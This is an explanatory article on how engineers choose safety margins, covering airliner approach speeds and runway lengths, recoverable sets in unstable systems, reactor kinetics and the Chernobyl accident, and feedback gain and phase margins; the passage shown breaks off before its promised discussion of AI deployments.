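# Safety Margins in Safety-Critical Systems: How They Are Chosen, and What This Means for AI Deployments

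## What is a safety margin, and what does it protect against?

A safety margin is the distance between the conditions a system normally meets and the point at which it fails or goes out of control. Engineers build margins into bridges, dams, nuclear reactors, aircraft and spacecraft because loads vary, materials fall short of their specifications, people react late and calculations contain mistakes. The French engineer Bernard Forest de Bélidor apparently introduced the idea to engineering in 1729, in a handbook on fortification and civil building. Laws and industry standards now set minimum margins for many kinds of structure and machine.

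Every safety margin has a drawback, usually added weight, added expense or reduced performance, so somebody has to decide how large it should be. That decision depends on three things: the system's dynamics (how fast it moves towards failure and how fast a correction takes hold), the outside events that disturb it, and the consequences of losing control. An airliner coming in to land is a simple example that involves all three. Later sections apply the same reasoning to AI systems.

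### Margin, factor and limit

Engineers use the term "safety margin" loosely. *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005), a working paper from the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, describes it as "a fuzzy term". Specialists agree that it means a distance between two values, but they disagree about which two values to use.

In the simplest sense, a safety margin is the distance between a system's expected operating condition and its failure limit, the point at which it stops doing its job. The safety factor expresses the same gap as a ratio of what the system can withstand to what its designers expect it to face. A cable that breaks at 30 tonnes and normally carries 10 has a margin of 20 tonnes and a safety factor of 3. A disturbance is an outside event, such as a gust or a flood, that pushes the system towards its limit. Loss of control means reaching a state from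 which the available corrections can no longer prevent harm. A system can pass a limit without losing control if those corrections can still bring it back.

Margins can be measured in several units. The cable's margin is a load, and a driver's gap to the car in front is a distance or a time. A margin can also be expressed as a probability, an approach the nuclear industry came to through experience. Designers had checked each reactor against a short list of severe accidents, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania followed a sequence outside such lists. When analysts consider every credible sequence, some will always exceed any limit they choose, so the Nuclear Energy Agency proposes asking how often the plant would exceed it. If the plant is more likely to exceed the limit than its designers thought, it has lost margin, even if it stays within the limit in every accident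 on the original list. Structural engineers use a related measure, the reliability index, which is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and failure.

### An airliner on approach

A wing's lift depends on its speed through the air:

L = ½ ρ V² S C_L

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient. The pilot raises C_L by tilting the wing more steeply into the oncoming air, but only up to a maximum. If the wing tilts further, the smooth flow over it breaks up, lift falls and the wing stalls. So for a given weight, the wing can only hold the aircraft up above a certain minimum speed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, does not let manufacturers declare a reference stall speed, V_SR, below that minimum. The test conditions in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.103, Stall Speed* (2022) are also cautious. For example,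 the centre of gravity must be where it gives the highest stall speed.

The margin starts from there. As the text stood in August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.125 Landing* requires an approach speed, V_REF, of at least 1.23 times the reference stall speed in the landing configuration, held down to 50 feet above the runway. With weight, air density and wing unchanged, the most lift the wing can produce at that speed, as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, is

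L_max / W = (V_REF / V_SR)² = 1.23² ≈ 1.51

The same gap is therefore 23 per cent when measured in speed and 51 per cent when measured in lift. An aircraft with a V_REF of 120 knots (222 km/h) has a stall speed of about 98 knots, which leaves a margin of about 22 knots. The 51 per cent figure is separate from the structural factor of 1.5 for aircraft, which concerns the strength of the airframe.

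Turning uses up some of the spare lift because part of the lift pulls the aircraft sideways. Holding height at a bank angle φ takes a total lift of W / cos φ, where W is the aircraft's weight. That is 1.31 times the weight at 40 degrees, and it reaches the full 1.51 at about 49 degrees. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.143 General* (2014) and its European counterpart, EASA's *CS 25.143 General* (2020), both require that the aircraft can make a 40-degree banked turn at V_REF without setting off the stall warning. This separate requirement is needed because the maximum lift of some modern wings drops as speed rises, so the 1.23 speed factor alone does not guarantee the turn.

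The 40 degrees are partly a matter of judgement. The FAA's *1-g Stall Speed as the Basis for Compliance With Part 25* (2002), which introduced both requirements, takes 25 degrees as the bank an aircraft needs on approach and adds 15 for gusts, turbulence and pilots who overshoot the intended angle. Some commenters on the draft wanted a rigorous study of gusts first, or an allowance of 5 degrees, the precision required in pilots' flying tests. The FAA declined, answering that the 15 degrees were not for gusts or piloting error alone and that they matched typical industry practice.

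A sudden change in wind can reduce the margin by lowering airspeed. If an airliner is flying at 120 knots and a 20-knot headwind suddenly dies, its airspeed briefly falls to about 100 knots because it is too heavy to speed up at once. Its available lift drops from 1.51 times its weight to 1.05. Losing 10 knots leaves 1.27, which is ample for straight flight but not for a turn banked at 40 degrees, so a gust and a manoeuvre that are each harmless alone can together stall the wing. Pilots therefore add speed in wind. The Flight Safety Foundation's *The Final Approach Speed* (2000) describes one common method, which is to add half the steady headwind plus the whole gust, usually up to a maximum of 20 knots.

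A 22-knot margin lasts 22 seconds if the aircraft slows by one knot per second, but only about seven if it slows by three. Part of the protection is therefore time to react. *§ 25.207 Stall warning*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that a pilot in a tightening, slowing turn who starts to recover one second after the warning can still avoid the stall. In icing conditions, the delay is generally three seconds.

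The third input is how serious a stall would be, which depends on height. The FAA (2022) lists a nose drop that the pilot cannot readily stop as one sign of a stall. The handling rules in the Code of Federal Regulations allow a certified aircraft to roll by up to about 20 degrees during a wings-level stall and recovery. The pilot then has to regain speed, and the quickest way is to descend. With gravity alone and no drag, getting from 98 knots back to 120 would take about 215 feet of height. An aircraft at cruising height can easily lose that much, but one crossing the start of the runway at 50 feet cannot, and its engines take time to deliver thrust, so a stall that would be an upset at altitude is a loss of control here.

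Accident figures are consistent with this difference in severity, though they cover the whole flight and more causes than stalls. According to Boeing data reported by Werfelman (2018), 14 commercial jet accidents from 2008 to 2017 were classed as loss of control in flight and killed 1,129 people on board, or about 81 per accident. Eight accidents in which the aircraft left the runway on landing killed 201, or about 25 per accident.

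### The margin a rule requires and the margin a system has

Regulators usually set their limits short of the point of failure. The Nuclear Energy Agency divides a reactor's safety margin into two parts. The first runs from the plant's calculated behaviour to the regulatory limit, and the second runs from that limit to the actual loss of function. The operator may reduce the first part to nothing, as long as the calculated results don't cross the limit. The regulator controls the second part, which has to cover whatever the calculations missed.

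The approach speed divides in the same way. In calm air, crews typically aim for V_REF plus five knots, so the example aircraft flies at 125 knots, five above the required minimum and 27 above the stall. But the margin above the stall is 27 knots only if the crew has the right stall speed. Stall speed grows with the square root of weight, so if the aircraft weighs 10 per cent more than the crew believes, it stalls at 102 knots instead of 98. At 120 knots, the crew would then appear to meet the rule exactly, but the lift factor would be 1.38 instead of 1.51.

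A change in the limit can also alter a margin while the required factor stays the same. In 2002 the FAA lowered the required approach speed from 1.3 to 1.23 times the stall speed, but it also redefined the stall speed. The old definition used the lowest speed a test pilot reached during a deliberate stall, when the wing of a modern jet might no longer be carrying the aircraft's full weight. The stall speed under the new definition was on average about 6 per cent higher, and 1.3 divided by 1.06 is 1.23, so most aircraft kept the same approach speeds. The required speed rose for aircraft whose old stall speed was unusually far below the true one. If test pilots had got the minimum speed down to 10 per cent below the true stall speed, the manufacturer could have met the old rule at only 1.17 times the true stall speed, with a lift factor of 1.37.

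### What extra speed costs

Approaching at 1.4 times the stall speed instead of 1.23 would give more protection against a stall, but the aircraft would reach the runway with more energy to lose, and that energy grows with the square of speed. The FAA's *Aircraft Landing Performance and Runway Excursion Mitigation* (2023) gives the rule of thumb that 10 per cent more approach speed means 20 per cent more landing distance. An aircraft that needs 3,000 feet at 120 knots would therefore need 3,600 feet at 132 knots. The distance increases more if the pilot lets the aircraft float above the runway to lose speed before touching down. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Landing Distances* (2000), 5 per cent more speed adds 10 per cent to the distance with a normal touchdown and 30 per cent with a delayed one.

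Runway length also has a safety margin. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.195 Airplanes* forbids an airliner to take off unless it could stop within 60 per cent of the runway at its destination. If that runway is forecast to be wet, a jet generally needs a runway 15 per cent longer. A jet with a landing distance of 3,000 feet in its flight manual therefore needs 5,000 feet of runway in dry conditions or 5,750 feet in wet.

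Forty per cent to spare sounds generous, but the manual's figure comes from test pilots who put the aircraft down hard and brake as strongly as they can at once. For crews checking their landing distance on arrival, the FAA publishes more realistic multipliers, which already include a 15 per cent safety margin. Taking that 15 per cent out again gives a rough idea of how much runway an ordinary jet landing uses:

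| Runway | Length required before departure | Ordinary landing | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5,000 ft | 4,360 ft | 640 ft |
| Wet, grooved, with reverse thrust | 5,750 ft | 5,010 ft | 740 ft |
| Wet, smooth, with reverse thrust | 5,750 ft | 5,740 ft | 10 ft |
| Wet, smooth, no reverse thrust | 5,750 ft | 6,780 ft | −1,030 ft |

On the dry runway, ordinary flying uses up about two thirds of the apparent 2,000-foot margin. On a smooth wet runway, a flight can satisfy the departure rule and still have no margin left, so the FAA urges crews to repeat the calculation before landing. The multipliers allow for some excess speed, but a further 10 per cent on top of that would add roughly 870 feet to the dry landing and, with the same braking, carry the aircraft off the end of the runway.

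The FAA counts about ten landing overruns a year, including both accidents and lesser incidents. In December 2005, a Boeing 737 landed in heavy snow at Chicago's Midway Airport. Earlier crews had reported good braking on the runway, but it was poor, which added some 2,000 feet to the stopping distance. The aircraft went through the airport fence and hit two cars, killing a child. Speed often contributes to other landing accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation found "high-energy" approaches to be a causal factor in 30 per cent of 76 landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. A sample made up only of accidents and serious incidents cannot show how risky a fast approach is, but it does show that approaching too fast is a real danger. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* listed runway excursions among that year's most common accident types, and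 no accidents from loss of control in flight.

A higher minimum speed can also cost airlines money, because they may have to carry less on flights limited by aircraft performance. When the FAA redefined the stall speed, it could have kept the factor at 1.3 and let approach speeds rise. It chose not to, because it judged from the existing fleet's record that the gain in safety would not justify the cost.

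The FAA faced a similar choice with the stall warning. The old rule put the warning seven knots above the old stall speed. Keeping a seven-knot gap above the new stall speed would have raised operating speeds, because aircraft must be able to turn without triggering the warning. Leaving the warning at the same speed would have alerted pilots only a knot or two before the stall. Commenters argued for both wider and narrower gaps, and the FAA settled on at least three knots or 3 per cent, whichever is greater.

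The same tradeoff explains the cap on wind additions. Beyond 15 or 20 knots, adding speed to protect further against a stall reduces the protection against an overrun. Wind shear, a sudden change in wind, can take away more airspeed than any reasonable addition would cover. When crews expect it, the Flight Safety Foundation advises them to delay the landing or go to another airport, and to add speed only if they can do neither.

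## How long is there to correct a deviation before control is lost?

The slowing airliner loses speed at a roughly steady rate, so a pilot with twice the margin has about twice as long to react. Other systems, which engineers call unstable, are harder to control because a deviation grows faster as it gets larger. A stick balanced on a fingertip falls faster the further it leans, and some aircraft and nuclear reactors behave similarly. A push that easily corrects a small deviation may be too weak to stop a larger one, so the margin depends on how fast the deviation grows, how strong the correction is and how long it takes to arrive.

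### The recoverable set

The simplest unstable system has a single variable:

dx/dt = ax + u

Here x is the deviation from the intended condition, a is the growth rate and u is the correction. With no correction, the deviation grows in proportion to e^(at) and doubles every 0.69/a seconds. Every real correction has a maximum strength, U. For example, a rudder can turn only so far, and a motor can deliver only so much force.

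Suppose the deviation is positive. The most a controller can do is push back at full strength, so that u = −U and

dx/dt = ax − U

The deviation shrinks only if ax is smaller than U, so x must be below U/a. At exactly U/a, the growth and the correction cancel out and the deviation stays constant. Above U/a, it keeps growing even at maximum correction. The same argument holds for negative deviations, so the system can recover only while |x| < U/a. These states make up its recoverable set, the set of all states from which the available corrections can still bring it back to safety.

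That result assumes an instant correction. In practice there is a response delay, T, the time from the start of a deviation until a correction takes effect, including detection, decision and action. If a gust knocks the system to x₀, the deviation grows to x₀e^(aT) before anything opposes it. That value must still be below U/a, so the condition becomes

|x₀| < (U/a) e^(−aT)

The table shows this limit for a system with a growth rate of 0.5 per second and a maximum correction of 1, and for two variations of that system.

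| System | No delay | 1-second delay | 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, U = 1 | 2.00 | 1.21 | 0.45 |
| Correction twice as strong (U = 2) | 4.00 | 2.43 | 0.89 |
| Growth twice as fast (a = 1) | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

In the first system, each extra second of delay shrinks the remaining usable region by 39 per cent. Doubling the strength of the correction doubles the limit at any delay. Doubling the growth rate halves the limit if the response is instant, but cuts it to a ninth with a three-second delay, because the exponent contains the product of the growth rate and the delay.

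Rearranging the condition gives the time available to respond, (1/a) ln(U/(a|x₀|)). In the first system, a deviation of 1 leaves 1.4 seconds and a deviation of 0.5 leaves 2.8 seconds. Detecting a deviation at half the size adds only one doubling time, so better sensors help less than one might expect.

A disturbance that keeps pushing in the direction of the deviation with constant strength D lowers the limit by a further D/a. With D = 0.2, the first system's limit drops from 1.21 to 0.81 at a one-second delay. At three seconds it drops from 0.45 to 0.05, which leaves almost no room for an initial deviation on top of the steady push.

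The same calculation gives the alarm and shutdown points. In the first system, an automatic shutdown that takes one second to work must start before the deviation reaches 1.21. An operator who takes three seconds needs an alarm before it reaches 0.45. The alarm therefore sounds first, and the automatic system can still act if the operator does not. If ordinary fluctuations already reach 0.45, an alarm set low enough to give the operator time will sound constantly, and the designers have to shorten the delay, strengthen the correction or slow the growth.

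Nuclear plants use a similar arrangement. The International Atomic Energy Agency training text *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019) distinguishes a safety limit, such as the fuel temperature at which damage may begin, from the settings that start the protective systems before the fuel gets that hot.

### Aircraft too unstable for a pilot

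Stein (2003) stresses that a controller whose corrections are limited in size or speed cannot stabilise an unstable system from every starting point. Skogestad, Havre and Larsson (2002), in *Control Limitations for Unstable Plants*, add that stabilisation may be impossible if measurement noise or disturbances require more correction than the equipment can supply.

Stein's first example is a balanced stick. If all its mass is at the top, the growth rate of its tilt is √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the stick's length, so short sticks fall faster than long ones. He estimates that balancing becomes much harder for a person once the stick is shorter than about 45 centimetres.

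In the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, deviations grew at a rate of up to 6 per second at some speeds, which is like balancing a 30-centimetre stick. At that rate, a deviation doubled in under an eighth of a second. On the simple model, a pilot who took a third of a second to respond could correct only deviations up to 14 per cent of the size that an instant correction could handle, so computers had to do the balancing. The designers accepted the instability because a less stable aircraft needs less downward force from its tail, which reduces drag and weight. They wanted only slight instability at supersonic speeds, but the centre of lift moves forward when an aircraft slows to subsonic speed, which made the instability much worse.

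Fuselage bending and the rate at which the computers sampled the sensors limited reliable control of the X-29 to frequencies below about 40 radians per second. That is less than seven times the growth rate, whereas Stein's rule of thumb is at least ten times. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the military standard for its feedback margins, which the next section explains. It completed 374 test flights without incident, but a short research programme is weak evidence of how such an aircraft would fare in daily service.

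Simulations of the X-29's controller show the edge of the recoverable set. The aircraft settled after small commands. Larger commands drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and from there a very small further increase made the aircraft diverge. Something similar happened to the Saab Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989 because its control surfaces could not move fast enough to follow the computer's commands. Engineers redesigned the control software, but a second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. The next redesign succeeded.

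### Why a reactor is slow enough to control

In a nuclear reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Reactivity measures how far the reactor is from a steady state:

ρ = (k − 1)/k

At zero reactivity the power is constant, and at positive reactivity it grows. A neutron typically lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second before a nucleus absorbs it. If every neutron appeared at the moment of fission, a reactivity of 0.001 would multiply the power by e, or about 2.7, every tenth of a second. The power would rise about 22,000-fold in one second, too fast for any operator or most machinery to respond.

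Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons arrive late. For uranium-235, about 0.65 per cent of the total come from the radioactive decay of fission products, on average some 12.6 seconds after the fission itself. These are the delayed neutrons, and the rest are prompt. As long as the reactivity is smaller than the delayed fraction, β, the chain reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons and has to wait for them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kinetics*, a set of lecture slides, derives an approximate growth time for this case:

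time to grow by a factor of e ≈ (β − ρ)/(λρ)

Here λ is the decay rate of the fission products that emit delayed neutrons, roughly 1/12.6 per second. At a reactivity of 0.001, the formula gives about 69 seconds. Power jumps by 18 per cent almost at once, then climbs slowly. One second after the change, it is up by about 20 per cent.

These figures assume that power rises in the same proportion everywhere in the core, that all delayed neutrons have the same average delay, and that reactivity stays constant as the reactor heats up. Delayed neutrons actually fall into several groups, with half-lives from about a quarter of a second to nearly a minute, so the true growth time would be somewhat different, but the difference of several hundredfold would remain. The same model gives the following growth times at higher reactivities.

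| Reactivity | Time to grow 2.7-fold, with delayed neutrons | If all neutrons were prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 69 s | 0.10 s |
| 0.003 | 14 s | 0.03 s |
| 0.005 | 3.7 s | 0.02 s |
| 0.00645 | 0.45 s | 0.016 s |
| 0.008 | 0.06 s | 0.013 s |

At a reactivity of 0.00645, equal to the delayed fraction, the reactor is prompt critical, which means prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction. DOE's *Stable Period Equation*, a page from a US Department of Energy handbook, explains that the growth time shortens smoothly as reactivity rises through this point, as the table shows. The point is still important enough that engineers use it as a unit of reactivity, the dollar. Normal operation never comes close to one dollar. A reactor that passes it could increase its power by several thousand per cent in under a second.

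The size of a dollar changes as fuel ages, because plutonium builds up and yields fewer delayed neutrons than uranium. In an example from the IAEA training text, the fraction of neutrons that are delayed falls from 0.0070 in a fresh core to 0.0054 at the end of the core's life. The margin to prompt criticality therefore shrinks by nearly a quarter without any change to the controls.

Prompt criticality does not always end in disaster. According to an IAEA training page, the specially designed fuel in TRIGA research reactors lets operators trigger it on purpose to produce short pulses of power. The outcome depends on whether the heat from the surge lowers or raises the reactivity.

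### How Chernobyl lost its margins

At Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, heat could raise reactivity. The water that cooled the core also absorbed neutrons. Blocks of graphite slowed neutrons down, which made them more likely to cause fissions. When water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons but the graphite still slowed them, so reactivity rose. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "void" means steam bubbles. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised analysis by the agency's safety advisers, reports that in a core with well-used fuel, losing all the water would have added four to five dollars of reactivity. In normal operation, other effects outweighed that of the steam, so a rise in power still reduced reactivity overall.

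On the night of 25–26 April 1986, the staff were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could power the plant's equipment until diesel generators took over. The reactor's power fell to about 30 megawatts, for reasons the IAEA could not establish, and xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the fuel. The operators pulled control rods out of the core to raise the power again. They reached only 200 of the planned 700 megawatts but went ahead with the test.

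The Chernobyl plant measured part of its safety margin as an operating reactivity margin, the equivalent number of standard control rods still in the core. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, staff needed the chief engineer's permission to run the reactor below 26 rods and had to shut it down below 15. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* reports that calculations after the accident put the margin at eight just before the test. The operators probably did not know this. The computer that calculated the margin took 10 to 15 minutes, was about 50 metres from the control desk and became unreliable that night.

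They also misunderstood the rule's purpose, which they thought was to keep enough rods available to even out the power across the core. But having so few rods in the core also strengthened the effect of steam on reactivity, until a rise in power caused a further rise. It weakened the emergency shutdown too, because a rod at the edge of the core has to travel some way before it absorbs many neutrons. In the simple model, the growth rate had risen and a correction would take longer to have a useful effect.

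The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. Stein estimated from the final surge that power was growing at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, doubling in less than half a second. In the simple model, if a correction builds up evenly over τ seconds, the recoverable set shrinks to (1 − e^(−aτ))/(aτ) of its full size. With a = 1.5 per second and τ = 18 seconds, that is about one twenty-seventh. The reactor was far more complicated than this model, and Stein was working from the incomplete account that Soviet experts gave in 1986, but neither fact can account for so large a mismatch in speed.

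The rods had a worse fault. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, to keep water out of the channel when the operators withdrew the rod. When a rod was fully out, 1.25 metres of water remained below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out, so an emergency shutdown began by adding reactivity in the lower part of the core. Engineers discovered this at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told other plants and promised changes but did not make them, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

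When the test began, the pumps powered by the slowing turbine lost speed, so less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled. After the shutdown rods started to move, power rose from a low level to an estimated 100 times full power in less than two seconds (nuceng.ca, 2004). The IAEA says nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but judges that inserting the rods was probably a decisive factor.

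A fast response doesn't protect a system if the correction at first makes the deviation worse. In 1986, the IAEA's advisers thought that an automatic shutdown the operators had disabled would have saved the reactor, and Stein makes a similar argument. The 1992 analysis withdrew that claim, because an earlier shutdown would have inserted the same rods into the same core and might have destroyed it sooner.

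The changes to the remaining reactors of this type, as the IAEA describes them, dealt with each of these weaknesses:

- Extra fixed absorbers and more highly enriched fuel reduced the effect of steam, and the rod margin rose to between 43 and 48.
- New rods left no column of water at the bottom of the channel.
- Full insertion came down from 18 seconds to 12, and 24 additional fast rods could remove more than two dollars of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds.
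- The control room gained a numerical display of the rod margin.

In the simple model, with a growth rate of 1.5 and the same final correction strength, cutting the build-up time to 12 seconds raises the recoverable fraction only from 4 to 6 per cent. Cutting it to 2.5 seconds raises the fraction to 26 per cent, so the fast rods were the more valuable change.

### Measuring the margin as time or distance

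Even with an accurate, up-to-date count of rods, the operators would not have known how many seconds they had. Some researchers therefore include time in the definition of the margin. Di Maio, Rai and Zio combine two numbers from repeated computer simulations of an accident in *A Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Margin Characterization Approach*. The first is the gap between a high estimate of a critical quantity such as temperature, usually its 95th percentile, and the limit, expressed as a fraction of the normal gap. The second is the grace time, a low estimate (the 5th percentile) of how long the quantity takes to reach that high value.

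Suppose that a coolant normally runs at 300 °C, has a limit of 340 °C and reaches 330 °C at the 95th percentile. The margin is 10 degrees out of 40, or 0.25. With the same margin, a grace time of ten minutes would let an operator diagnose the fault and act, while ten seconds would leave the response to automatic systems. Di Maio and colleagues calculate that 72 simulations are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the highest temperature and the shortest time among them are cautious estimates of the two percentiles, provided the two quantities are uncorrelated. That confidence covers only the sampling, so more runs will not reveal a fault that the simulation leaves out, such as the Chernobyl rod fault.

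Time can also help people decide which hazard to deal with first. *Safety Supervisory Control, Model-Based Hazard Monitoring, and Temporal Logic* (Favaro', 2016) proposes ranking hazards by how close each is to causing an accident, and applies the idea to rejected take-offs. Pilots generally follow a decision speed, V1, below which they may abandon the take-off and above which they should continue. But some take-offs abandoned below V1 have ended in accidents, while others have been abandoned above V1 without an accident.

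Speed alone does not determine whether an aircraft can stop before the end of the runway. An aircraft at 140 knots (72 metres per second) that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 864 metres to stop. If the pilot takes two seconds to start braking, it needs 1,008 metres. With the same delay on a slippery runway that allows only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1,440 metres. If 1,200 metres of runway remain, the aircraft can therefore stop in time in the first two cases but not on the slippery runway.

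A different approach measures the distance between a system's changing state and a safety boundary chosen in advance. Badreddin and Abdel-Geliel (2005) call this distance the dynamic safety margin in *Dynamic safety margin principle and application in control of safety critical systems*. They designed a controller to preserve it and tested the controller on the fluid level in two connected tanks, both in simulation and on the real equipment. The distance is informative only if the boundary allows for delay. In the first system in the table of limits, a deviation of 0.5 looks far from the limit of 2, but with a three-second delay it is already too late to recover.

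Aviation researchers have tried to define the boundary for a whole aircraft. In *An optimal control framework for estimating autopilot safety margins*, Govindarajan, de Visser and colleagues attribute 22 commercial jet accidents and 1,991 deaths between 1999 and 2008 to loss of control. They describe quantitative criteria that Wilborn and Foster drew up to identify loss of control in flight data. The criteria are five envelopes, or permitted regions, for the airflow over the aircraft, its attitude, the loads on its structure, its pitch control and its roll control. Leaving an envelope often comes before a loss of control but is not the same as losing control.

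Other researchers calculate the safe region directly. They start from the conditions in which an aircraft can fly steadily, then work out which states it can reach from there and which it can return from. The safe region consists of the states in both groups. The states the aircraft can return from are the recoverable set again, this time with many variables instead of one.

Govindarajan and colleagues take such a region as given and ask which autopilot commands are safe within it. Their method finds a range of commands within which no sequence can take the aircraft out of the region during a chosen period ahead. The period must be long enough for the consequences of a bad command to appear; otherwise, the permitted range will be misleadingly wide. They tested the method on a simulated airliner whose elevator, the surface that controls pitch, had lost much of its effect. The aircraft left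 the safe region only after the permitted range had been ignored for a long time, and the range shrank quickly beforehand, which would give a crew some warning.

The guarantee holds only if the computer has an accurate model of the aircraft. Ice or damage can change how an aircraft flies and shrink its safe region. Govindarajan and colleagues note that loss of control can develop within seconds, so the computer would have to detect the change almost at once. It would also have to do so without moving the controls to test the aircraft's response, which would be too dangerous in a failing aircraft. Until it detected the change, it would show the crew margins calculated for an aircraft without ice or damage.

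## How much error can a feedback controller tolerate?

A feedback controller measures a deviation, applies a correction that depends on its size, and measures again. The computers that balanced the X-29 repeated this loop 40 times a second for pitch. Their designers calculated the corrections from a mathematical model of the aircraft, and every such model contains errors. A control surface may have a stronger or weaker effect than wind-tunnel tests suggested. Signals may take longer than expected to pass through the sensors, the computers and the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. Feedback margins measure how large these errors can become before the corrections themselves make the aircraft unstable.

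### Gain margin and phase margin

Take again the unstable system dx/dt = ax + u, with a growth rate of 0.5 per second. A simple controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation T seconds earlier:

u(t) = −K x(t − T)

K is the gain, meaning the strength of the correction per unit of deviation, and T is the response delay. The deviations are small enough that the correction never reaches its maximum strength.

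If K is below 0.5, the correction is weaker than the growth and the deviation increases. If K is too high, the controller keeps pushing hard after the deviation has shrunk. It drives the system past zero, then has to push it back from the other side, and each swing is wider than the last. Between these extremes, the system is stable as long as the delay is shorter than

T_max = arccos(a/K) / √(K² − a²)

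| Gain, K | Longest delay before instability |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.77 s |
| 1 | 1.21 s |
| 2 | 0.68 s |
| 4 | 0.36 s |
| 5 | 0.30 s |

Suppose the controller has a gain of 1 and a delay of 0.3 seconds. The system would become unstable if the gain fell below 0.5 or rose above about 4.9. The ratios between the current gain and these limits are the gain margins, which engineers usually give in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which doubling adds about 6. The margins here are 6 dB downwards and nearly 14 dB upwards.

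The delay could grow by 0.91 seconds, from 0.3 to 1.21. The phase margin is this allowable increase expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle of oscillation. At the limit, the system would oscillate once every 7.3 seconds, so 0.91 seconds is an eighth of a cycle, or 45 degrees.

This controller just meets the usual requirements for flight control, which *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer) gives as 6 dB in both directions and 45 degrees. An aircraft that meets them stays stable if its control surfaces have twice or half their expected effect, or if its corrections arrive up to an eighth of a cycle late. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) compares a 25 per cent change in gain to misjudging the effectiveness of every control surface by 25 per cent. Engineers can also test the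 margins directly by raising the gain or the delay step by step, as *Time Domain Stability Margin Assessment* (Clements) describes for NASA's Space Launch System rocket.

The same phase margin allows less extra delay in a faster loop. In one flight condition, the X-29 had a phase margin of 45 degrees at 1.4 cycles per second, which allowed 0.09 seconds of extra delay. In a faster and more unstable condition, it had 35 degrees at 2.3 cycles per second, which allowed 0.04 seconds.

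### Small errors that combine

Each of these margins applies only if nothing else is wrong. In the example, doubling the gain uses less than half of the upward gain margin, and adding 0.4 seconds of delay uses less than half of the delay margin. Making both changes destabilizes the system, because at a gain of 2 it can tolerate a total delay of only 0.68 seconds, and the total is now 0.7.

Much smaller errors can combine in the same way. An oscillation that travels once around the loop returns as a correction, which should oppose the original deviation. If the correction lags by half a cycle, or 180 degrees, it reinforces the deviation instead, and if it is also as strong as the deviation, the oscillation sustains itself. Engineers call this combination of a strength ratio of 1 and a lag of 180 degrees the critical point.

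The phase margin is the spare lag at the frequency where the strength is 1. The gain margin is the spare strength at the frequency where the lag is 180 degrees. Neither covers the frequencies in between. A hypothetical loop might respond like this:

| Frequency | Strength of returning signal | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1.0 | 135° |
| Middle | 0.8 | 170° |
| Higher | 0.5 | 180° |

The top row gives a phase margin of 45 degrees and the bottom row gives a gain margin of 6 dB, so the loop passes both tests. But at the middle frequency, a gain 25 per cent too high and an extra lag of 10 degrees would together bring the loop to the critical point, though neither error would do so alone.

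The stability margin covers such combinations. Engineers plot the loop's response at each frequency as a point, with the strength as its distance from the centre and the lag as its angle. The margin is the shortest distance from any of these points to the critical point. In the hypothetical loop, it is at most 0.25.

This margin is closely related to how well the loop resists disturbances. If L is the loop's response, written as a complex number, its sensitivity is

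S = 1/(1 + L)

Sensitivity is the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback. At a sensitivity of 0.1, feedback removes nine tenths of the effect, and at a sensitivity of 2, feedback doubles it. The stability margin equals 1/M, where M is the peak sensitivity across all frequencies. A loop close to instability has a small margin, so it strongly amplifies disturbances at some frequencies.

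A known peak also guarantees minimum values for the other two margins. The course notes *Limitations for SISO systems* (SISO means one input and one output) derive them:

gain margin ≥ M/(M − 1)  phase margin ≥ 2 arcsin(1/(2M))

A sensitivity peak of 2 guarantees that the gain can double and that the phase margin is at least 29 degrees. The peak must be 1.31 or lower to guarantee a phase margin of 45 degrees. Grauer points out that good gain and phase margins put no upper limit on the peak.

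### Bode's integral

A designer might hope to make the sensitivity low at every frequency. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers, published a theorem in 1945 that rules this out. In its general form, it applies to any stabilising controller whose loop response fades quickly enough at high frequencies:

∫ ln|S| dω = π × (sum of the system's unstable growth rates)

The integral runs over frequencies ω from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If the system and its controller are both stable by themselves, the right-hand side is zero, so every reduction at some frequencies requires an equal increase at others. For example, halving disturbances across a band 10 radians per second wide means doubling them across another band of the same width, or raising them by 26 per cent across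 a band three times as wide.

In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) described the integral as a conservation law. He called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Others call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises it somewhere else.

Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, in *What's New is What's Old*, show the effect in a controller for a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite. They varied the controller's bandwidth, which is roughly the range of frequencies over which it acts effectively:

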